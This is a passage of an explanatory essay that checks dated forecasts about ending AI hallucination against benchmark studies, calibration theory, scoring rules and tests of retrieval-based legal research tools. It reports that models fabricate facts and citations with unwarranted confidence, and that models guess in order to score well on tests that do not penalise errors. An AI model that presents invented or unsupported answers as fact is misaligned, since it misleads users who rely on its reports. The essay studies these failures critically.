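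But these are difficult specialist questions, and the models had to answer them without looking anything up. A study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, came closer to ordinary use. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

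That 20% is exactly the share of errors that Suleyman allowed, so the result of a bet between him and Marcus on this study would have depended on rounding and on what counts as a major problem. Answers with smaller inaccuracies did not count towards the 20%. But the broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, so the products had another half a year to improve before the deadline. Broadcasters are also likely to judge strictly, since the assistants draw on their reporting, and news is an unusually hard subject for a language model because the facts may be newer than its training data.

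On some other tasks, the products were well within the limit. The software company Vectara measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarize a short document. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, quotes its July 2026 figures as 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, and 7% for the newer GPT-5.4. If Suleyman meant summaries, he could claim that his forecast was right.

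### One year later

Artificial Analysis revised its benchmark in October 2026. Version 1.1 drops the old public questions and those that had become too easy, corrects ambiguous or faulty questions, and adds new ones. Its 3,000 questions are all private, and models answer each one once, without tools. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models' index scores averaged 2 points lower on the new version, with a median difference of 0.6, so comparisons between the versions are rough but reasonable.

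The table below converts the published results for both versions into shares of all questions. Where the published figures do not determine an exact share, the table gives the range of possible values.

| Results from | Model | Version | Right | Wrong, among all questions | Wrong, among questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | under 22% | 22–28% | 28% |
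| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| Spring 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 1 | under 57% | 7–17% | 17% |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 46% | 20% | 36% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 1 | 56% | 38% | 86% |
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 20–32% | over 60% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 50% or less | 2–4% | 4% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 45% or more | 2.3% or less | 4.2% |

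The ranges for October 2026 come from the index. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score when version 1.1 launched, at 48. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, so it must have got at least 20% wrong to score no higher than 48. Gemini 4 Argon had a very low hallucination rate, so the same limit means it got at most half the questions right. This assumes that Artificial Analysis took the accuracy and hallucination figures on its results page from the same runs as the index.

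The 4.2% figure for Gemini 4 Carbon comes from Voss, writing for a small news site, who says that Carbon hallucinated "at 4.2% on factual questions", the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% correctly. Voss does not give the denominator. Voss also says that an earlier model, Grok 4.2, hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions it was asked, but Artificial Analysis lists 22% for a version of Grok 4.20 as a share of the questions not answered correctly. Voss seems to have confused the two rates, and probably did the same with Carbon.

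The 4.2% figure for Carbon is plausible. Artificial Analysis had already measured 4% for Argon, the model Google launched a month before Carbon, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed Argon's overall gains partly to fewer hallucinations. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon first on AA-Omniscience, and Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, described it as the least likely of the leading models to hallucinate. If 4.2% is a share of the questions that Carbon did not get right, it answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly.

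The lowest rate among the well-known models fell from 28% in November 2025 to 17% in spring 2026 and about 4% that autumn, a drop of more than four fifths within a year. Comparing Carbon with GPT-5.5, which had a reported rate of 86% a few months earlier, would overstate the progress as a 95% drop in half a year. The two rates have the same kind of denominator, and the change of version cannot account for much of the 82-point gap. But the models came from different companies, and GPT-5.5 answered nearly everything, while Carbon abstained on nearly all the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Grok 4.20 already had a rate of 17% when GPT-5.5 had 86%.

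### False, or only late

Judged by the generous deadline and the 20% limit, Suleyman was wrong about difficult closed-book questions, but not by much. In November 2025 the best model exceeded the limit by two to eight percentage points, and by the following spring Grok 4.20 was under it. Anyone who reads the forecast as a claim about where the technology was heading can fairly say it was off by a few months.

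However, models kept the error rate down mainly by abstaining, as Google's show most clearly. Gemini 3 Pro got 56% of the questions right on the old version of the test and, judging by its index score, over 40% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon got at most 50% right on the new version and no more than 4% wrong. The new questions are slightly harder, so Argon may know as much as its predecessor or somewhat more, but that can't explain why nearly all the wrong answers disappeared. Argon must have abstained on close to half the test instead of guessing.

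For users this is a great improvement, because people look elsewhere after an "I don't know" but not after an invented answer. It is also what many researchers had recommended. But Suleyman expected the end of hallucination to have profound implications, and he presumably didn't have in mind a model that declines to answer half of the hard questions. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers of any model in October 2026, but it was still wrong at least 20% of the time, and users who wanted the fewest wrong answers had to choose a different model. Google offered Argon and Carbon only to selected users at launch.

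People also had practical reasons to care about the forecast date. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report that cost about AU$440,000 and contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation. Voss cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 court cases involving citations fabricated by AI as of June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. This rise is weak evidence about error rates, since more lawyers were using AI, more judges were checking for it, and fabricated references were becoming rarer in the newest models. But it does show what could happen to professionals who acted as though hallucination had ended by the forecast date.

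The result is different under the stricter thresholds. No prominent model at the end of 2025 was close to the Manifold commenter's limit of about 3% wrong with more than half of the questions attempted. Gemini 4 Carbon may have reached it a year later on a harder test. If its first place on AA-Omniscience refers to the index, it must have beaten Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48, which at Gemini's error rate requires slightly more than 50% correct answers. Hallucination in that sense could be called largely eliminated by late 2026, but only for one model that few people could use, and only because it declined to answer questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

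### Marcus's own forecasts

Marcus also made forecasts throughout these years. In September 2023, in GZERO Media's *Is it possible to create artificial intelligence that doesn't lie?* (2023), he went "on the record" that GPT-5 would continue to hallucinate if it was just a bigger version trained on more data, and that the same was true of GPT-6. Because of that condition, his forecast would not have been wrong if GPT-5 had been built differently and had stopped hallucinating. But GPT-5 did continue to hallucinate, with a rate above 84% on the first AA-Omniscience test.

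Marcus published a longer list of forecasts for 2025 in *Review of past predictions*. He predicted that hallucinations, reasoning mistakes and a general lack of reliability would "continue to haunt generative AI". He also predicted that companies would endlessly hype AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, but that the agents would be far from reliable except possibly in very narrow uses. The broadcasters' study and AA-Omniscience both confirm the forecast about hallucination. Suleyman's description of Copilot Actions in December 2025 fits the forecast about agents well, although one product is weak evidence.

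These forecasts were right, and in 2023 they were minority views, at least among the Metaculus forecasters. They were also easy to get right, because any noticeable rate of error confirms "continue to haunt". That phrase is as vague as "largely eliminated", but it favors the pessimist, whereas Suleyman's wording favored the optimist. Marcus's list included the prediction that hallucination would persist through 2025, but not whether the best rate would be 28% or 80%. Nothing in it suggested that the rate could drop to 4% within another year.

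His broader claims have done worse. In the AFP interview of May 2025, Marcus argued that language models were not the way to valuable AI and that developers should pursue neurosymbolic AI, which combines learned networks with explicit logical rules. He warned that neglecting it would delay AI "that can help us beyond just coding". About seventeen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 72% of a set of research-level physics problems from which Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest, and 63% of a set of scientific research tasks. This is considerable help beyond coding, and it came from the line of models he had dismissed. Marcus could fairly answer that these models succeed because they had tools such as the programming language Python, which works by exact rules, so the combined system is neurosymbolic in a sense. But that doesn't support his warning about delay.

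One thing he asked for in 2023 has partly happened. In May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for harmful hallucinations in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Voss reports that the court ruled the summaries were Google's "own statement", not just search results it displayed. Whether courts elsewhere will follow is uncertain.

Marcus also eventually made a bet, with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, rather than with Suleyman or Hoffman. They are betting on which of a set of tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They took the tasks from bets Marcus had proposed in 2023 and 2024, leaving out robotics. A panel of judges will decide the outcome. A task counts if AI could do it at a modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has built the system.

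## The forecasts that better training would teach models not to invent

Altman and Suleyman gave dates without explaining how developers would meet them. Ilya Sutskever and Raza Habib also explained what they thought would fix hallucination, so readers can check their reasoning as well as their timing. Both thought that pretraining gave a model the knowledge it needed, and that better training afterwards would stop it from making things up.

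### Two views of one training step

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke to the journalist Craig Smith shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Smith had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it correctly described him as a journalist who had worked for various newspapers but credited him with awards he had never won. In HackerNoon's edited transcript, *An interview with Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI*, Sutskever says he is "not that confident" that such limitations will "still be with us two years from now".

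In pretraining, a model learns about the world by predicting text, and Sutskever claimed that pretrained models "already know everything they need to know about the underlying reality". Their output is worse than their knowledge, so OpenAI adds reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Sutskever was "quite hopeful" that improving this step would teach models not to hallucinate. He saw "quite a high chance" that the approach would "address hallucinations completely", but when he asked whether a model would really learn this, he answered "let's find out".

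"Completely" means elimination, the strictest grade, but Sutskever put no date on it. The two years he mentioned referred to the limitations of language models in general. Combining the two remarks gives a forecast of elimination by March 2025, which is bolder than either remark alone. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, thought language models lacked a non-linguistic model of the world. According to Turing Post's *LLMs hallucinations*, he did not expect human feedback alone to solve the problem.

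Habib's forecast, made a year later at a Fortune conference on 16 April 2024, had a clearer date. He was chief executive of Humanloop, a London startup that worked on training language models more efficiently. Royle (2024) reported in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* that Habib called models "surprisingly well calibrated" before training on human preferences, meaning that their confidence in an answer is a good guide to whether it is true. "We then train them on human preferences and undo this," he said. He argued that "the knowledge is kind of there already", so developers only had to work out how to preserve it, which he said, when pressed, would happen "within a year".

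Sutskever expected more and better RLHF to end hallucination, whereas Habib thought that RLHF, as developers practiced it, was damaging the thing that could end it. Habib also said language models could be useful even if hallucination was not solved, and pointed out that people were used to imperfect tools such as search engines, which return a list of links instead of an answer.

Hallucination had not been solved by either date. GPT-4.5, released a month before Sutskever's two years were up, answered 37% of SimpleQA's questions wrongly, and o3, released as Habib's year ended, answered 51% wrongly. Royle's headline used the weaker word "solvable", which would require only that somebody had found a method by then, but Habib himself was answering a question about how long solving the problem would take.

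### Calibration before and after human feedback

Habib's description of the training was largely right. Researchers test calibration by grouping a model's answers by the probability it gave them and checking how many in each group are correct. In a perfectly calibrated model, 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% are right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots this for multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint both plots as evidence that the pretrained model is well calibrated and that later training can disturb this. RLHF thus made GPT-4's probabilities less reliable, as Habib complained. But the OpenAI report also credits it with better scores on measures of factuality, which is the kind of improvement Sutskever hoped for.

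*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) narrows down the cause by comparing three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and a version also trained on sample conversations were both better calibrated than a third, which was then trained on people's preferences using direct preference optimization, a simpler alternative to RLHF. Calibration differed because pretraining gives the best score to a model whose probabilities are accurate. Preference training instead rewards the answer people like better, and a model can earn that reward with probabilities that are far too high.

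Later training does not always make calibration worse. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that take images as well as text, before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Calibration got worse on some sets of questions but improved more often. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested chat models only in the chat format, so the format itself might explain some of the apparent damage. These models often begin a reply with a word like "Certainly" or "Sure", which distorts measurements that use the probability of the first word.

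The damage also seems to be partly reversible. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o gave its answer a probability of 100% on 22.7% of the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and GPT-4o mini did so on 45.7%. A statistical correction, applied after the model had answered, brought the average gap between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy to 4.8 percentage points on MMLU and no more than that on the other exams. Such a correction can only work if the model's original probabilities still contain information, though distorted, about how likely its answers are to be right. Calibration had also improved between model generations. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers that GPT-4 gave with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were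 right only 55% of the time.

This evidence made Habib's optimism reasonable, but most of it came from multiple-choice questions, where the model picks from supplied answers instead of inventing its own. Habib also spoke of asking a model how confident it is, which tends to produce inflated figures, whereas the GPT-4 plots use the probabilities the model computes internally.

### Why a well-calibrated model still makes up birthdays

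Habib treated calibration as most of the solution. But Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) proves that a model well calibrated after pretraining has to invent facts of a certain kind, even if its training text contains no errors.

The argument starts with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Some people's birthdays appear many times in the training text, and others only once, perhaps in an obituary. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the text are about people whose birthday appears only once. The mathematician Alan Turing devised a way to estimate from this share how much the text is missing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the next sighting has about a 20% chance of being a species not yet on the list. Likewise, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same kind of source would be about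 people whose birthday the model has never seen.

Pretraining teaches the model to produce text that resembles its training text, so it will state birthdays missing from that text about as often as real documents do. It has no basis for choosing the date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The model should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The facts that appear only once are used to estimate how many facts are missing altogether, and the model won't necessarily get those single-appearance facts wrong.

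The original proof did not cover prompts or abstention. Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025. For birthdays, their result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the share of training facts that appear once, *N* is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. With a billion examples, the second and third terms come to about half a percentage point each. If *s* is 20%, the error rate is at least about 19%, minus δ.

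The argument then depends on δ, the difference between how often the model produces statements it rates as relatively likely and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small. If the model produced such statements too rarely, raising all their probabilities together would improve its predictions, so training would do that. A model that never errs on such facts must have a large δ, so it no longer imitates its training text.

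Kalai and colleagues also proved a more general result that covers other kinds of error. They consider a test in which a model must sort statements into valid and invalid, where half are valid and half are random errors. A calibrated model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate on this test. For birthdays it has never seen, the model can only guess, so it sorts half the statements wrongly, which means that nearly every such birthday it generates is wrong.

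The theory fits country capitals, which appear often in training text and which models rarely get wrong. It fits less well with invented references, which are still among the best-known hallucinations even though books and articles also tend to appear many times, on publishers' pages, in reference lists and on their authors' websites. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models are a poor way to store titles, less reliable than a database. The bound gives only a minimum number of errors, and a model can make many more.

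"Calibration" means different things in the theorem and in Habib's proposal. A model that gives each possible birthday a probability of 1/365 has the right confidence, but it will still print a date if it has been trained to complete the sentence. Accurate confidence becomes useful once the model also has a rule for answering "I don't know" when its confidence is low. Preserving calibration through RLHF would have kept the information that such a rule needs, but developers would still have had to train the model to follow it.

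### Why later training did not supply the rule

People who rate answers can penalize a falsehood only if they notice it, which makes it harder to use RLHF to teach a model when to abstain. Smith knew which prizes he had won, but a stranger would have had to look them up. Kalai and colleagues note that RLHF and similar methods have reduced errors such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, perhaps because raters are likely to recognize them.

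Kalai and colleagues put more weight on how developers and test makers score the finished model. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday has one chance in 365 of earning the point. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure.

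They checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. An admission of ignorance might score only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while the grading instructions allow a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence the examiner wants before the model answers. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

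*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, and the term *pt* cancels from both sides, leaving *p* > *t*. The model should answer only if its confidence is higher than *t*.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it would gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 75% it would break even, and at 60% it would lose 0.6 points on average. Guessing a birthday at random loses almost 3 points on average. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for each error, which makes the threshold 50%.

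Kalai and colleagues show the case for penalties most clearly by comparing two models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, while the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. If only right answers count, o4-mini scores higher, but any penalty above about 0.04 points per error puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. At a penalty of 3 points, o4-mini scores −201 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −56, both below the 0 that a program would score by always abstaining.

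In a later version of the research, published in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the two models again, once with the plain questions and once with instructions to make a best guess because only correct answers would count. GPT-5-mini left 63% of the plain questions unanswered and got 16% right. When told to guess, it answered nearly everything and got 22% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20%. For every hundred questions, it gave about 62 more answers but only about 6 more correct ones. It had been right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer the first time. It was therefore abstaining mostly where its guesses were bad, which is close to what Habib thought possible, though OpenAI released the model about four months after his deadline.

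This also weakens the claim that the tests are to blame. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, taught a model to abstain on half of SimpleQA's questions while the popular tests still gave no credit for abstaining. Test makers' rules penalize honesty on leaderboards, but developers can still use other rules in their own training.

### The theorems about inevitability

The 2025 paper argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have had no training after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues give a simple example of a system that never hallucinates, a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything outside its range. But some readers took the paper as proof that hallucination can never end. Illinois Tech Library's *Hallucinations are inherent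 to AI*, a guide to using AI in research, lists the paper among its references and tells students that hallucinations are now known to be inevitable.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) goes further, with a proof that covers every possible language model, however it was trained. They use a diagonal argument, a standard method in the theory of computation. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then imagine a world in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 100 is wrong about question 100 and every question after it, and every other model is likewise wrong about infinitely many questions. The proof counts abstaining as an error.

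The proof is valid, but it defines the truth in this imaginary world specifically so that the models will get it wrong, so it doesn't show that a model must get birthdays or court cases wrong. Suzuki and colleagues make a related objection in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). They accept that every model errs on infinitely many inputs, but they prove that enough training data of good enough quality can make the probability of meeting such an input as small as desired.

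The two results can both be true. Suppose users ask the first question on an infinite list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 correctly makes infinitely many errors, but users will see one only about once in a million questions.

The proof by Xu and colleagues matters very little for a dated forecast. Its truth doesn't depend on the date, so it cannot distinguish a forecast for 2025 from one for 2035. It refutes Sutskever's "completely" only if he meant every conceivable input, which is an uncharitable reading. The theorem by Suzuki and colleagues removes an objection in principle, but it doesn't support any particular year because it doesn't establish when developers will have enough data. The birthday example suggests that they could need a lot of data, since adding more text also adds more people who appear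 only once.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem counts against anyone who expected larger models and cleaner text to end hallucination with no change in the later training. It does not refute Sutskever or Habib, who were both relying on that training. But it does show that they needed a bigger change than it seemed, because the later training had to teach the model to depart from the text it had learned to imitate, and to do so only when it didn't know the answer.

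### Do models now abstain when they should?

By 2026 some models did this well and many did not. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* includes a test of four leading models from February 2026, using a simple safeguard. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then gave its first answer if it judged that the two agreed and abstained otherwise. The table below shows the share of wrong answers, calculated as the difference between the paper's figures for accuracy and for a score that deducts one point per error.

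| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5, which already abstained on about a third of the questions. So the models had information about their uncertainty that they were not using. The safeguard also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, which would lower their scores on an ordinary leaderboard.

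The researchers then told the models how they would score the answers. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. With a penalty of 3 points per error, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard, so each would have done better by never answering. They still answered many questions on which they were less than 75% likely to be right.

Şenol and colleagues tested abstention more directly in August 2026. They gave 14 models 3,000 questions that the models should have been unable, or unlikely to be able, to answer. The questions were about invented people and places, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, or documents from which the researchers had deleted the answer. GPT-4o mini abstained or hedged least often, on 28% of the questions, and Claude 4.5 Haiku most often, on 86%. GPT-4o mini gave a flatly wrong answer to 65% of the questions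 and Claude 4.5 Haiku to 11%.

Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4-mini gave flatly wrong answers to 63% of the questions, only slightly fewer than the much older GPT-4o mini. Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, did about as well as Claude 4.5 Haiku. The researchers excluded any response that used step-by-step reasoning, so the results may understate what the newer models can do in normal use. People who checked a sample of the labels found that the automatic grading exaggerated the differences between models.

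GPT-5.4-mini's results fit Habib's theory particularly poorly. It had the second-best calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) of the 14 models when it gave a plain answer, but it abstained or hedged second least often. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged the most but had only average calibration. Fourteen models are too few to prove that the two abilities are independent, but a model can clearly have relatively good calibration and still answer when it shouldn't.

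Models can also fail to apply knowledge that is, in Habib's words, "kind of there already". In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and had models choose between the two names. In one example, the text describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, and a model may still choose Einstein over Enrico Fermi because it associates the theory so strongly with Einstein. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% over 2,925 questions. In many cases, a model that chose the wrong name answered correctly when the researchers asked about the relevant facts separately. A rule for abstaining would prevent such errors only if the model were also unsure of its choice.

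The strongest evidence for both forecasters is Gemini 4 Carbon, which by November 2026 gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on only about 4% of the AA-Omniscience questions it didn't get right. Training can evidently make a model abstain on hard factual questions almost whenever it should. But this result came more than a year and a half after both forecasters' dates, and in the meantime OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had hallucinated more than their predecessors.

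### Whether test makers changed their scoring

Test makers have changed some of their scoring since 2025, mostly by adding new measures. Artificial Analysis now counts hallucination in its overall index, so guessing can lower a model's place in at least one prominent ranking. Anthropic's early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. This rule is still lenient because it rewards any guess that is more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that such a threshold doesn't suit every purpose, since misstating an elevator's capacity limit does more harm than expanding an acronym incorrectly.

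The older tests have mostly kept their rules. SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing faults in software, scores an incorrect fix the same as an admission of uncertainty. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields, uses plain accuracy as its main score and reports calibration separately. In mid-2025 most models had calibration errors above 70%. But a good calibration score would not show that a model had stopped hallucinating, because a model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

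Kalai and colleagues want the established tests to state a penalty for wrong answers in each question, as some school exams do. A model could then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, and developers would no longer have to give up accuracy to reduce hallucination. They concede that chatbot users seldom specify a confidence threshold. A model that learned to abstain only when it saw a penalty could score well on such a test and still invent answers for its users.

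## The forecasts that looking up sources would end hallucination

Sutskever and Habib expected better training to stop models from misusing what they knew. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed that models look up every answer instead of relying on memory. In a question-and-answer session at Nvidia's conference in March 2024, he said hallucination was solvable. "Add a rule: For every single answer, you have to look up the answer," Dataconomy quotes him as saying. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2024) quotes him as saying that the AI "should do research first" to find out which answers are best. He also suggested that a system should be able to admit when it doesn't know, according to Digital Watch's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI hallucinations are solvable*.

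Huang was describing retrieval, usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Researchers had published the method in 2020, and companies were already selling products built on it. He gave no date, and "solvable" only means that a solution is possible, so nobody can say that his forecast failed. But he described the solution as a rule that developers can simply add, which makes it sound quick.

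He sounded less confident eight months later. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reports that he spoke there on 23 November 2024, when it gave him an honorary doctorate. In the quotation that Sensi SL reposted, Huang said users still had to decide whether an answer was "hallucinated or not hallucinated". He wanted answers that people could "largely trust", and thought the industry was "several years away" from them. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'* adds that Huang, whose company Nvidia sells computing hardware, expected this to take more and more computing.

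Both statements can be true, since a known method may still take years to perfect. The second is easier to judge because it has a rough timescale and a standard, though "largely trust" is a much weaker standard than "solved". Several years from November 2024 means 2027 or later on most readings, so the estimate is not yet due.

### "Hallucination-free" products

Companies that sell research tools to lawyers went further than Huang, making claims about products already on the market. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024) collected their statements. LexisNexis advertised that its Lexis+ AI "delivers 100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts", because it answered from reliable sources or not at all. Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on "the trusted content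 within Westlaw", its legal database. In February 2024 one of its executives said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Anyone with a subscription could test these claims immediately, but the result would depend on what the companies meant by hallucination. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for cases, statutes and regulations that don't exist, while another used it for responses that "sound plausible but are completely false". LexisNexis's slogan covers only the linked citations, so it is true if every link leads to a real document, even when the answer is wrong.

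### How looking something up can fail

A retrieval system has to find documents, select the relevant ones, read them correctly and write an answer that they fully support. An error at any of these steps can make the answer wrong.

Systems that look up sources usually search for text similar to the question. They convert the question and every document into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and return the closest matches even when no document answers the question. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the plaintiff was called Luther and the short court order, written by a different judge, contained the word "judge" nine times.

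Selecting the right text is particularly hard in law, because whether a text applies depends on the court and the date as well as the wording. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It linked to a real case that was still valid, but the answer relied on that case's description of *Casey*.

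The reading errors were often basic. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*. It also said that the court in a lawsuit about the virtual world Second Life had recognized users' full rights in the digital content they created, but the court was only describing an announcement by the company being sued.

When a model writes its answer, it can still add things that are in none of the documents. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Errors can also start with the user's question. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article from DeepLearning.AI about a February 2026 test on BBC news stories in six languages, points out that a wrong name in the question makes a correct answer less likely. A model may also fail to extract facts from a document in a language it has not learned well.

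Several of these answers cite a real source for a claim it does not support. Magesh and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous than an invented case. A lawyer can discover that a case is invented by searching for it, but has to read and understand a real case to notice that it does not support the claim.

Because the steps depend on each other, small failure rates add up. Suppose each of the four steps succeeds 95% of the time and any failure ruins the answer. The chance of a good answer is then

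0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

so almost one answer in five is bad. A perfect search engine would raise the figure only to about 0.86, because the other three steps would still fail as often as before. To get 99% good answers, each step would have to succeed about 99.75% of the time.

These numbers are illustrative and assume that the steps fail independently. A real system can do better if it detects that its search found nothing useful and declines to answer. It can also do worse, because most answers contain several claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims is entirely right only about 60% of the time. The error rate per answer is therefore usually higher than the error rate per claim.

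### The Stanford test of legal tools

Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, tested three of the legal tools in spring 2024 with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand to avoid suspicion that they had chosen ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 had answers that depended on the court or the date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise, such as that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

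The researchers graded the answers by hand. They called an answer accurate if it was correct and cited valid sources for its main points. They called it incomplete if the tool declined to answer or answered correctly without citations. They called it hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Someone who had not seen the first grades then regraded 48 answers and gave 85% of them the same grade.

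The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers, and is calculated from the other columns.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated, among all questions | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, gave no more hallucinated answers than Lexis+ AI, but only because it seldom gave a complete answer. When it did, it hallucinated almost half the time. It could search only articles written by the company's own lawyers, not cases and statutes. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and so had more chances to make a mistake.

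The researchers also put the same questions to GPT-4 without retrieval, and it hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, which makes the comparison more informative. But the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discouraged it from abstaining and probably made retrieval look better than it was. Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

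The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises and less accurate on the kinds of questions lawyers actually research, so trick questions do not explain the results.

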